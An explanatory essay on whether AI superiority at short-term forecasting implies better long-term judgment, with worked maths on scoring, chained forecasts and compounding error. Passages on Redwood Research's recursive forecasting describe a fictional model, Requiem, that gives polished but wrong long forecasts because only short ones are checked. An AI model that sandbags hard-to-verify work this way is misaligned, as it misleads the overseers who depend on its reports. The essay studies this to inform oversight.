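# Does long-term judgment reduce to a chain of short-term predictions?

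## The argument from short-term to long-term superiority

Forecasting means putting probabilities on future events and then checking them against what happens. AI systems have become good at it for events a few weeks or months away. One might infer that a system that predicts the next month better than any person should also predict the next decade better, since a decade is only 120 months, and that people should therefore leave long-term decisions to it. If that is right, humans lose one of their main reasons for keeping an oversight role, meaning a position from which a person or system can check, correct or veto another system's long-term decisions.

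Suppose an energy ministry has used an AI forecaster for two years. Every week officials ask it about events one month away, such as whether the wholesale price of electricity will pass a certain level or whether a port strike will end. Its probabilities have been more accurate than those of the ministry's analysts and of a hired team of superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Now the ministry must choose between building nuclear plants and building wind farms with storage, and the choice will commit it for ten years. The minister wants to let the system decide. When an analyst objects, the minister replies that the system has beaten the analyst month after month, and asks why anyone should expect a different result over 120 months.

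The case assumes a little more than the evidence supports. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) indicate that the best AI systems of 2026 are about level with top human forecasters, not clearly better. But the minister's reasoning depends on what a good monthly record shows, whenever AI surpasses human forecasters.

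### How to score a forecast

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the outcome. The horizon is one month for the ministry's routine questions and ten years for the power stations.

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

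Suppose the grid operator issues a shortage warning in two months out of ten. A forecaster who knows only this long-run rate can forecast 20% every month. The squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 in each month with a warning and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 in each month without one, so the Brier score is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.16. A better-informed forecaster who gives 40% in the two months with warnings and 10% in the other eight scores (2 × 0.36 + 8 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.08.

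The flat 20% is a baseline, a forecast anyone can make from long-run averages or simple trends alone. Skill is how much a forecast improves on the baseline, and one common way to compute it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. Here, skill is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.16 = 0.5. The better-informed forecaster halved the baseline's error without ever putting the probability of a warning above 50%.

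The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model of 2025. These scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so they are difficult to compare across question sets. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains an index that the institute uses on its own benchmark, where answering 50% to every question earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The typical superforecaster gets 68.9, so even very good forecasters remain far from knowing the future. A person would get the same score by giving a 68.9% probability to each of a list of events that all then happened, which works out to a Brier score of about 0.097.

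Some of that distance comes from irreducible uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that remains for the best possible forecaster with the information available. In a fair coin flip, all the uncertainty is irreducible. The best forecast is 50%, which is also the baseline, so no one can have skill above zero. New information, such as data from a new sensor or survey, can reduce uncertainty that was irreducible last year.

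How much of a ten-year question is irreducible also depends on whether it calls for a state prediction or a statistical one. A state prediction is about the condition of a system at a given time, such as the price of electricity at noon on a certain day ten years from now. A statistical prediction is about averages, frequencies or ranges over a long period, such as the average price over the decade or the number of winters with shortages. Weather forecasts are state predictions and climate projections are statistical ones. The ministry mostly needs statistical predictions, but not only those, because a single war or reactor accident in a particular year could determine which programme was the better choice.

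### The five premises

Parts of the minister's reasoning appear in print, often as an intuition the writer then questions. For example, Barak and Edelman allow in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI superiority in every job might seem "obvious", and then argue against it. The version below is a reconstruction and has no single author.

1. A long-run outcome is the product of short-run changes.
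2. A forecaster who is better at each step is better at the whole chain.
3. At the long horizon, something predictable remains for the better forecaster to find.
4. The skill measured on short questions is the skill the long chain needs.
5. Long-term judgment is nothing more than prediction.

Therefore the better short-term predictor is the better long-term judge, and a weaker predictor has no useful oversight role.

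Premise 1 seems almost trivially true, since everything that happens in a decade happens in some month of it. Electricity demand in ten years is today's demand multiplied by 120 monthly growth factors, so growth of 0.2% a month compounds to about 27%. A forecaster can therefore make a chained forecast by predicting one month ahead, treating the answer as the new starting point, and repeating. A direct forecast instead predicts the distant outcome without intermediate steps. The premise would fail in practice if the chain had to include things that monthly forecasts can safely leave out. A reactor vessel wears very little in a month, and few young engineers leave for other trades in that time. No official would think to ask about either in a weekly round of questions, yet either could determine whether the plants are running in year nine.

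The argument for premise 2 is that small errors should add up to less than large ones. They do when the errors are of the same kind, but a small consistent bias can add up to more than larger random errors. Suppose one forecaster overestimates the monthly change in the electricity price by €0.10 every time, and another misses by €0.50 in a random direction. The first is more accurate every month. After 120 months, however, the first forecaster's chained forecast is €12 too high, while the second's errors have largely cancelled out, leaving a typical error of about €5.50 (0.50 × √120). Monthly feedback might reveal the bias in time to correct it, or the bias might be too small to notice among the month's other surprises.

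The AI's monthly record also comes from predictions that each started from the actual state of the market. In a chain, every prediction after the first starts from the AI's own previous prediction, so an error in one can cause errors in later ones.

Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a way to get long-horizon forecasts from models that pursue only short-horizon rewards, and it shows that how errors accumulate depends on their type. Developers who want an early forecast of a November election would ask the model in August what it will predict in September about its own October forecast. In September they would ask it to predict its October forecast, and in October to predict the election result. They would reward each answer by comparing it with the next one, and the last answer by comparing it with the result. Error from the model's lack of knowledge about elections enters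 only once, however long the chain. But if the model expects its next answer to be biased in a consistent direction, it adds that bias again at every link. In one worked example, this bias grows linearly when the reward is a Brier score and exponentially when it is a logarithmic score. Training should counteract the bias, since every link also produces an observable error to correct.

Even a flawless chain of short-term predictions can beat the baseline at ten years only if the outcome is still partly predictable that far ahead, and premise 3 says that it is. There are good reasons to expect this. Most people who will be working in ten years are already alive, power stations last for decades, and averages can stay predictable long after particular states no longer are. But the premise is false for any quantity whose predictability limit, the horizon beyond which no forecaster can beat the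 baseline, is shorter than ten years. Past that limit, the AI and the analyst have the same best forecast, so the AI's greater ability gives it no advantage.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans even at forecasting much closer geopolitical events, such as elections, because the "irreducible error" is high and people are already close to it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes them in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, usually disagrees with the pair but had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. In the same essay, he describes a small long-term test in which he asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. All three may have found the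 same real information about the future, or they may have had little to go on beyond fifty years of failed vaccine efforts and given something close to a baseline.

The minister's reply to the analyst depends most on premise 4. Many people find the premise natural, since habits such as looking up base rates and keeping an open mind ought to help at any horizon. In *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future*, Zhang (2022) says many people believe that great short-range forecasters are more likely to be great long-range ones, and somewhat shares this view. Zhang also says it is unclear whether the way to get better at long-range forecasting resembles existing methods.

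Electricity demand shows how the premise could fail. Weather can change demand by several per cent from one month to the next, hiding underlying growth of 0.2%. A system could therefore rank first at monthly predictions by using weather forecasts well, even if it cannot estimate the growth rate. Over ten years, the effects of weather average out, and the growth rate determines almost all of the change in demand.

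Redwood Research's proposal opens with a fictional example of a different failure. A model called Requiem beats the best superforecasters at one month, but its three-month forecast of an election is polished, persuasive and wrong. During training, developers could check its short forecasts against events, but they could judge the long ones only by how good they looked at the time. Requiem was largely capable of good three-month forecasts, but its training had given it no incentive to produce them.

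Evidence that would settle premise 4 is scarce. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found that they were often too imprecise to judge. Muehlhauser adds that most can't be compared with a baseline, so even a correct forecast may have been an easy one. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, calls superforecasters "an imperfect fit for long-term questions". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open research problem how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional kinds of question.

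Premise 5 takes the argument from forecasting to deciding. Decision theorists often split a choice into the probability of each outcome under each option and the value of each outcome. If the ministry has already settled how to weigh cheap power against blackouts and a spoiled coastline, only prediction remains, and the best predictor should do it. The premise is false if the ministry has not settled those weights, or if part of the work is noticing an option that nobody has proposed, such as paying factories to use less electricity. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes forecasting, which is "evaluative" and good at answering questions, from deciding what deserves attention, which is "generative". Harford adds that planning exercises have value beyond the numbers they produce, because they bring experts and decision makers together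 to think.

The ministry also needs probabilities that reflect what building nuclear plants would cause. Alexander explains that a conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead. The economy may be more likely to do badly if the opposition wins an election, merely because a bad economy helps the opposition win. Similarly, electricity may tend to be expensive in countries that have just built nuclear plants because governments build them when they fear a shortage. Judging what the plants would cause is still prediction, but a forecaster's record on questions like "will the strike end?" does not show whether they can do it well.

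Millner and Heyen's *Prediction* (2021) also complicates premise 5, arguing that short-run predictions can partly replace long-run ones if decision makers can adjust as they go. A wind programme is easier to adjust than a nuclear plant, because a ministry that stops halfway keeps the turbines it has built, whereas a half-built nuclear plant generates no power. Part of long-term judgment may therefore be choosing how firmly to commit. This both helps and hurts the AI's case, since a ministry that revises its policy every month can benefit from better monthly forecasts without chaining them into a ten-year forecast.

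### Three different conclusions

The minister's "therefore" covers three claims, and the evidence could support one of them without the others.

The most modest claim is that the AI is at least as accurate as people at ten years. This can still hold even if premise 3 fails. If nothing is predictable at that horizon, neither the AI nor people can beat the baseline, and a tie is enough to satisfy the claim. But the AI has to recognise that nothing is predictable there, because a confident forecast with no basis scores worse than the baseline.

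The claim that the AI keeps a lead of the same size at ten years is much stronger. Suppose the AI has a skill of 0.50 at one month against the analyst's 0.40, and a skill of 0.03 at ten years against the analyst's 0.02. The AI is still the better forecaster at ten years, but its lead has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.01, and the ministry would have to make many ten-year decisions before the difference showed. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of Barak and Edelman's essay suggests a possible reason for this pattern. Stronger and weaker predictors both do well on easy, near questions, and they can't be far apart on very distant ones because even the best possible forecast contains little information. The gap is widest in between, where good predictions are possible but hard to make. If so, a lead measured at one month might grow for a while before it shrinks.

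A lead in accuracy, however large, does not by itself show that nobody needs to oversee the system. That conclusion also requires premise 5 and the minister's unstated assumption that a person who predicts less well has nothing to add to a system that predicts better. The analyst may be wrong more often than the system but on different occasions, in which case their disagreements identify decisions that deserve a second look. Someone also needs to check whether an answer from a system like Requiem is its best forecast or only its most presentable one, and the analyst might be able to investigate this without being able to produce the forecast. But each time the analyst overrules a correct forecast, the ministry makes a worse decision, and this will happen more often if the system's real lead on ten-year forecasts is larger.

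## When chained predictions keep their accuracy

The minister's first two premises are partly claims about arithmetic: a decade consists of months, and a forecaster who is better at each month should be better at the decade. This section starts with a forecaster who makes no errors, then allows small ones, and then turns to real forecasts.

### Exact one-step predictions

Probability theory gives premise 1 a precise form. For any sequence of events X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, the chain rule of probability is

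P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × P(X₃ | X₁, X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given". The probability of a particular ten-year history is the probability of its first month, times the probability of its second month given the first, and so on. The rule holds for any events whatever. So a forecaster who always knew the exact probability of the next month's events, given everything that had happened before, would also know the exact probability of every possible decade. To get the probability of a power shortage in the final month, the forecaster would add up the probabilities of all the histories that end with one.

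In practice, it is hard to account for "everything that had happened before". Even if months differ only in whether they have a shortage, there are 2¹¹⁹ possible histories leading up to the last month of the decade. A process has the Markov property if its present state contains everything in its past that is relevant to its future, so a forecaster who knows that state can ignore how it came about.

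Suppose shortages on the ministry's grid have this property. After a month with a shortage, the probability of a shortage the next month is 60%. After a normal month, it is 10%. To find the probability of a shortage two months after a shortage, the forecaster adds the probabilities of two paths. The shortage could continue through both months (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), or it could stop for a month and then return (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04). The total is 40%.

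The Chapman-Kolmogorov equation extends this to any number of steps:

P(state j after m + n steps | state i now) = Σₖ P(k after m steps | i now) × P(j after n more steps | k).

The proof in Lancaster University's *Markov chains* splits the event by the intermediate state k, applies the chain rule, and then uses the Markov property to drop the starting state i from the last factor. If P is the table of one-step probabilities, the table for m steps is the mth power of P.

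On the ministry's grid, the chain gives a 30% probability of a shortage after three months, 20.02% after twelve, and 20% to many decimal places after 120. These probabilities are exact, so chaining loses no accuracy. But after a year the forecast is practically the same as the baseline, because shortages occur in 20% of months in the long run. Premise 1 can therefore be entirely true of a quantity for which premise 3 is false.

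### What a complete state requires

Chaining predictions worked in the previous example because the current month contained all the relevant information. Suppose instead that shortages come from one large plant that alternates between two months of repairs and two months of operation, and that the forecaster does not know this. The months then repeat the pattern shortage, shortage, normal, normal.

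Half of all shortage months are followed by another shortage, so a forecaster who sees only the current month is right to give a 50% chance of a shortage next month. Chaining that forecast also gives 50% for two months ahead, but the true probability is zero, because the second month after a shortage is always normal. The forecaster's monthly record would show no fault, since 50% is the best possible one-month forecast from that information. Yet an analyst with the same information could forecast two months ahead perfectly by doing it directly, using records of what happened two months after past shortages.

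The chain would predict every later month correctly if the forecaster remembered the last two months, which together show where the plant is in its cycle. In principle, enough memory makes any process Markov, because the whole history can count as the state. But that state gets longer every month and almost never recurs, so the forecaster has few if any past cases to learn from.

For the ministry, a complete state would have to include slow changes that monthly questions miss, such as wear in a reactor vessel or the loss of young engineers. The forecaster would then have to predict each added variable too, because the second link of the chain needs next month's value of every variable in the state. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) cites this as the reason chaining is not feasible when there are too many potential predictors. Three of the eight econometric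 models in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison of methods for predicting how much prices will fluctuate, have the same problem. They use extra indicators, such as sudden price jumps, whose future values they cannot predict, so they forecast each horizon directly.

### Small errors and large ones

Premise 2 is about forecasters who are better than others without being exact. Its weakness shows up even when the state is complete and only one number is in doubt. Let x be the gap between the electricity price and its long-run average, and suppose that

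x(t+1) = 0.99 x(t) + noise,

where the noise is independent at each step, with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, 1% of the gap closes at each step. The baseline is to forecast no gap at all, and its mean squared error at any horizon is the long-run variance of x, which is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99²) = 50.25.

Forecaster A thinks that gaps persist indefinitely and uses 1.00 in place of 0.99. Forecaster B thinks that they close by 3% a step and uses 0.97. At a horizon of h steps, a forecaster who uses the number b multiplies today's gap by bʰ, and the mean squared error is

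50.25 × [(0.99ʰ − bʰ)² + 1 − 0.99²ʰ].

The squared difference is the forecaster's own error, and the rest is irreducible uncertainty, which is the same for every forecaster. The table adds forecaster C, who uses 0.98.

| Mean squared error | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster (0.99) | 1.000 | 9.15 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| A (1.00) | 1.005 | 9.61 | 39.7 | 63.7 |
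| B (0.97) | 1.020 | 10.55 | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| C (0.98) | 1.005 | 9.53 | 34.8 | 46.3 |
| Baseline | 50.25 | 50.25 | 50.25 | 50.25 |

A is more accurate than B for the first 48 steps and less accurate after that. From step 69, A is also worse than the baseline. A wrongly treats every shock as permanent. After 100 steps, the correct forecast keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of today's gap, but A's forecast keeps all of it. B errs in the other direction and keeps only 5%. This puts B's forecast close to the baseline, which is a fairly good forecast when little is predictable.

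A and C have the same one-step error, so nobody could tell from a record of one-step forecasts, however long, which to trust at 100 steps. The one-step errors of A and B do differ, but only by 0.015, while the random shock alone contributes about 1. It would take several thousand steps to distinguish that difference clearly from chance, and the minister has only two years of monthly results.

If two forecasters both use positive numbers below the true 0.99, or both use numbers above it, the one closer to 0.99 is more accurate at every horizon, because raising positive numbers to a power does not change their order. This is why C beats B throughout. The order can reverse when they err on opposite sides, though a forecaster with a large enough one-step lead will still be ahead at a given horizon. A would still beat B at 100 steps if A used 0.996, an error less than a third the size of B's.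 So premise 2 is safest when the AI's errors resemble the analyst's but are smaller, or when they are very much smaller. A lead on one-month questions does not show that either is the case.

### Chained and direct forecasts of real data

Economists have long had to choose between chained forecasts, which they call iterated, and direct ones. To forecast unemployment two years ahead from monthly data, they can estimate how each month's unemployment depends on that of previous months and apply the result 24 times, or they can directly estimate how unemployment depends on its values 24 months earlier.

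Theorists tended to favour the direct method because it does not depend on having the right one-month model. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) compared direct and chained forecasts on 170 monthly series about the US economy from 1959 to 2002, including employment, interest rates and prices. It used autoregressions, which predict a series from its own recent values, and made each forecast using only the data available at the time. It used four ways of choosing how many past months to include, each with a chained and a direct version, which gave eight methods for every series.

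The method with the lowest error was a chained one for 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months. The gains were modest. At 24 months, direct forecasts had on average 5 to 10% higher squared error than chained forecasts when both used the same rule for choosing past months. Marcellino and colleagues attribute the result to the larger variance of direct estimates. Forty-four years of data contain 528 months but only 22 separate two-year periods, so the monthly relationship is much easier to estimate.

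The main exception was a group of 35 series for prices, wages and money. When the models used only the previous four months of data, direct forecasts of these series 12 months ahead had on average 13% less squared error than chained forecasts. When the models used the previous twelve months, the advantage disappeared. Values in these series seem to depend on values from many months earlier, and as with the plant under repair, the chain worked better once the state included more of the past.

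This is good evidence that chaining need not ruin a forecast over 24 steps. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because it compares two ways of using the same kind of model rather than a strong forecaster with a weak one. A chained forecast can also beat a direct one and still have little skill.

Later work has mostly explained when each method works better. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, conclude from theory and simulations that chaining is better when data are scarce and horizons long, and that direct forecasts may be better when the model's dynamics are wrong. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, prove a version of this for linear systems. If the forecaster observes the full state, chaining a one-step model makes the best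 use of a large dataset, and its advantage over direct forecasting grows with the horizon. If part of the state is hidden and the forecaster uses only the latest observation, the direct forecast is at least as good as the chained one with unlimited data, and can be much better.

In one example, the forecaster sees a noisy reading of one variable but not a second variable that drives it. The best one-step forecast multiplies the current reading by about 0.99. Chaining that forecast for 20 steps multiplies the reading by 0.80, whereas the best direct 20-step forecast multiplies it by 0.37. Each step in the chain is the best forecast given what the forecaster can see, and more data would not help.

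Somalwar and colleagues also used the forecasts to control simulated systems, which is closer to what the ministry wants to do. In one system with a hidden variable, the controller based on direct forecasts kept the system stable, but the one based on chained forecasts did not.

These proofs are for linear models, and chaining can have a further advantage in nonlinear ones. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, point out that applying a nonlinear formula twice produces a richer formula. If the one-step rule multiplies the last two values together, the two-step rule also contains squares and higher products, which a direct model of the original form could not represent. They tested this with very small neural networks on a standard dataset of readings from electricity transformers. Two steps ahead, the chained networks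 had lower average error than the direct ones but varied more between training runs.

In their analysis, uncertainty about a model's parameters grows along a chain to roughly the one-step uncertainty times an amplification factor that depends on the process and the horizon. In the 0.99 example, an error of 0.001 in the coefficient becomes an error of about 0.037 in the multiplier at 100 steps. Past that horizon the amplification declines, because the true multiplier and the forecaster's estimate of it both approach zero. It would not decline this way in a process where disturbances grow.

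A chained forecast can also be more accurate than a direct one and still come with an unreliable estimate of its uncertainty. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *Local Projections or VARs?*, which covers estimates of how an economy responds over time to events such as a tax change. Chained estimates that use only a few past periods usually have lower mean squared error than direct ones because they extrapolate long-run effects from short-run patterns. This extrapolation can introduce bias, and their confidence intervals are unreliable because they leave that bias out. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore recommend direct estimates, or chained ones that use many past periods, to researchers who need to report uncertainty accurately. A ministry making a ten-year commitment also needs an accurate measure of uncertainty, because it has to know how wrong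 the forecast might be.

The forecaster can also choose how much time each prediction in the chain covers. The model in *TSSM* (2026) forecasts conditions at weather stations, using historical records at every step. Chaining two 120-hour forecasts, or five 48-hour forecasts, was more accurate than making a single 240-hour forecast. But chaining does not always help models that learn from data, because receiving their own outputs as inputs can cause errors.

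Influenza forecasts allow a more direct test of premise 2, because they show whether the best models at one week are still the best at four. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) compared 26 versions of forecasting models on about twenty years of weekly data from ten US regions. They ran one model, a neural network for sequences called an LSTM, both chained and direct. At one week, the chained LSTM had a mean squared error of 0.121 and the direct LSTM 0.145. At four weeks, the chained version had 0.829 and the direct version 0.735. The chained LSTM ranked second on one-week forecasts but thirteenth on the average over all four weeks.

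The ranking also changed between two models that both used chaining. At one week, ARIMA, a traditional statistical method, had an error of 0.145, and Chronos-Bolt-base, a model trained in advance on many kinds of data, had an error of 0.183. At four weeks, after four chained predictions, ARIMA's error was 1.981 and Chronos-Bolt-base's was 1.305.

The best model at one week, which combines several other forecasters, was also the best at two, three and four weeks, and most of the leading models stayed near the top. One-week accuracy was therefore a useful but incomplete guide to four-week accuracy. For example, training one model on about 100,000 time series from many different fields before it saw any influenza data barely changed its one-week error, which went from 0.129 to 0.130, but reduced its four-week error from 0.722 to 0.677.

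### Forecasting the next forecast

Redwood Research proposes recursive forecasting, in which the model predicts its own next forecast instead of the next state of the world, as it would in a chained forecast. The real events of each month inform the next answer.

In the election example, suppose the model's estimate of a candidate's chance of winning is 55% on 7 August, 60% on 7 September and 70% on 7 October, and the candidate wins. If the penalty is the squared error, the penalty for the August estimate is now its squared difference from the September estimate, (0.55 − 0.60)² = 0.0025. The penalty for the September estimate is (0.60 − 0.70)² = 0.01. The October estimate is compared with the result, so its penalty is (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09.

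Only the last penalty depends on the election result. But the 55% is a usable election forecast from the day the model gives it, and developers can score it after one month instead of three. The shorter wait matters for a model like Requiem, the fictional forecaster that tries hard only on questions that will be answered soon.

The reason a prediction about a prediction can serve as a forecast of the election is the law of iterated expectations:

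E[ E(Y | what I will know later) | what I know now ] = E(Y | what I know now).

The forecast one should make today is the average of the forecasts one expects to make later, with more information. Suppose that in August the model assigns equal probability to September's news raising its forecast to 60% or lowering it to 50%. The August answer with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 55%, which is also the model's actual probability that the candidate will win. The argument works backwards from the election. The model does best in October by giving its actual probability, so it does best in September by giving the average of the probabilities it might give in October, and likewise in August.

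The law requires the later forecaster to know everything the earlier one knew and to answer honestly, but it doesn't guarantee that the forecaster is well informed. A model with no knowledge of elections could forecast 50% every month and be consistent until the votes came in.

Developers have long trained AI systems in a similar way, using temporal difference learning. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, introduced these methods as a general class and proved that, in special cases, they converge on the right predictions. His example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Conventionally, the forecaster would wait until Saturday and compare each prediction with the weather. In temporal difference learning, the forecaster compares Monday's prediction with Tuesday's and learns from any change. Sutton argued that for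 most real prediction problems this takes less memory and computation and gives more accurate predictions.

The usual update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the prediction in the current state, V(s′) is the prediction in the next state, r is any reward received in between, γ is a discount on later rewards and α is the learning rate. Redwood Research maps the election onto this rule by letting s be 7 August and s′ be 7 September, with r = 0 and γ = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the change from 55% to 60% would move the model's August prediction to 55.5% the next time it met a similar situation.

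Temporal difference learning makes a system better at predicting, while recursive forecasting is mainly a way to get a model to use an ability it already has. Redwood Research therefore hopes that recursive forecasting could work fairly well even before any training, if the model believes developers will score its answers as they have described.

An optimistic bias about the election itself enters the chain only once, as ignorance about elections does. But if the model inflates every number, including its predictions of its own forecasts, the bias compounds.

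How fast the error grows along the chain depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the model maximises its expected reward plus a small bonus of 0.1 × p for giving a higher probability p, and let q be its prediction of its own next answer. Under a squared-error penalty, its best answer is p = q + 0.05. Each link adds five percentage points, so a probability that would be 55% without the bonus becomes 70% after three links. Under a logarithmic score, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, the best answer satisfies p − q = 0.1 × p(1 − p). For an unlikely event, this multiplies the probability by about 1.11 at each link, so 1% becomes 3.4% after twelve links.

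How much training corrects the bias depends on how strong the bias is at the start and how efficiently the model learns. Redwood Research describes a proposal and reports no experiments, so we don't know how well the correction would work in a real model.

A monthly chain of predictions for the ministry's ten-year choice would have 120 links. Developers could score the first answer after a month, but they could score a prediction against the actual outcome only in year ten. Redwood Research considers that final score essential, because without it the model could give arbitrary answers as long as they agreed with its later ones. The method also requires that developers keep control of the scoring for the whole decade and that the forecasts have little influence on the outcome. Developers could practise on questions that resolve within a year and tell the model that they will score the ten-year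 ones in the same way. The ministry would then be relying on the model to believe them, and would have to choose between the nuclear plants and the wind farms long before the last score arrived.

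## Compounding error in learned world models

Most of the chains in the previous section were formulas with a few coefficients. To forecast a decade of electricity markets step by step, an AI system would probably need a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment's state changes, usually given an action. Researchers build world models mainly for robots, games and video. In these areas, a chain of several hundred predictions covers seconds or minutes, so researchers can check it against what happened. Nobody can yet do that for the minister's 120 months. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges.

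### Training on real states, running on predicted ones

Developers usually train a world model on recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action taken in it, and the state that followed. Training aims to reduce the model's one-step error, the error of a single prediction made from a true state. To predict further ahead, developers feed each prediction back into the model, producing a sequence of states called a rollout. As *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a video model learns from clean, real frames but later works from its own predictions, so small errors compound into drift. Learned weather models and language-model agents have the same mismatch between training and use.

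Suppose a driving model has learned from recordings of careful drivers, whose cars nearly always stay close to the middle of the lane. In a rollout, each prediction is the starting point for the next. If the model predicts a car 10 centimetres too far to the left, a few more errors in the same direction put the car on the verge. The recordings contain no cars on the verge, so training never corrected the model's predictions about what happens there, and it may predict that the car keeps going through a hedge. The model's test score won't reveal this problem if the test recordings also contain only cars in their lanes.

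In a ten-year rollout of the electricity market, errors could likewise produce a combination of prices, demand and storage that has not occurred in any past month. The real market may also move into unfamiliar states, for example if data centres come to use half of the country's power. Then even a rollout with no errors so far would have to continue from a state unlike any in the model's training data.

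### A bound on the error

How far a rollout can stray depends on whether errors shrink or grow over later steps. If two pendulums start at slightly different angles, friction brings both to rest at the bottom, so a small mistake about the starting angle fades. But if two poles balanced on end lean in slightly different directions, they soon fall far apart, so a small mistake about the starting lean grows.

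Let L be the largest factor by which the model can multiply the difference between two states in one step. Let f be the true rule for getting from one state to the next and g the model's version of it, and suppose the model's one-step error is never more than e. After h − 1 steps, the true state is s, the predicted state is ŝ, and the distance between them is E(h − 1). The error after the next step is the distance between g(ŝ) and f(s). It can be no larger than the distance from g(ŝ) to g(s), the prediction the model would have made from the true state, plus the distance from g(s) to f(s):

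E(h) ≤ |g(ŝ) − g(s)| + |g(s) − f(s)| ≤ L × E(h − 1) + e.

Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most e. The rollout starts from the true state, so E(0) = 0, E(1) ≤ e, E(2) ≤ e + Le, and in general

E(h) ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹) = e(Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is exactly 1, the sum is eh.

| Largest possible error | 10 steps | 50 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 6.5e | 9.9e | 10.0e |
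| L = 1 | 10e | 50e | 120e |
| L = 1.1 | 15.9e | 1,164e | about 927,000e |

With L = 0.9, the error stays below 10e however long the rollout is. With L = 1, the bound grows linearly, and with L = 1.1, it grows exponentially.

This partly supports premise 2. For a given L, halving the one-step error halves the bound at every horizon. But with L = 1.1, the bound doubles about every seven steps. If the minister's AI made half the analyst's monthly error, and errors grew as fast as the bound allows, the AI's forecast would reach any given level of error only about seven months later than the analyst's.

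*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of the bound for systems with random outcomes, where the error is a distance between the predicted and true probability distributions. If the one-step error is at most e from every possible state, L can be the smaller of the model's factor and the real system's. The paper also shows the bound is tight for deterministic linear models.

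In most rollouts the actual error will be smaller, because errors in different directions partly cancel. But good results on one-step tests do not establish e or L. Such tests usually report the average error, while e is the largest error. They also start from true states, so they do not measure L, which depends on how the model treats states that differ from the true ones.

### What imitation learning shows about long horizons

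In imitation learning, a system learns a task by predicting what an expert would do next. Its mistakes affect its later inputs, as they do in a rollout, and theorists have worked out in some detail how the resulting error depends on the horizon.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitation learner's total error can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose a task has T steps and the learner errs with probability ε at each step along the expert's own path. The chance that it makes its first mistake at any given step is about ε. After that mistake, it may be in unfamiliar states and err at every remaining step, adding up to T mistakes. Since the first mistake could happen at any of the T steps, the expected total is at most T²ε.

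Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example that closely resembles a chained forecast. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and errs at rate ε when it receives the correct previous item. When it runs on its own outputs for T items, the expected number of mistakes can be

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2.

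At an error rate of 0.1% over 120 items, the expected number of mistakes is about 6.7. It would be 0.12 if someone supplied the correct previous item every time.

Their algorithm, DAgger, reduces this growth by changing the training data. The learner attempts the task, an expert gives the right action for every state the learner reached, and developers retrain the learner on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. If a single mistake adds at most u to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the total added loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits. This bound grows linearly with the horizon T as long as u does not grow with T. In a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

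DAgger needs an expert who can give the right answer for any state the learner reaches. To train a world model this way, developers would need a source of correct outcomes for imagined states. A physics simulator can provide these for many robots, but no one can tell the ministry what would have followed from an imagined electricity market in year six.

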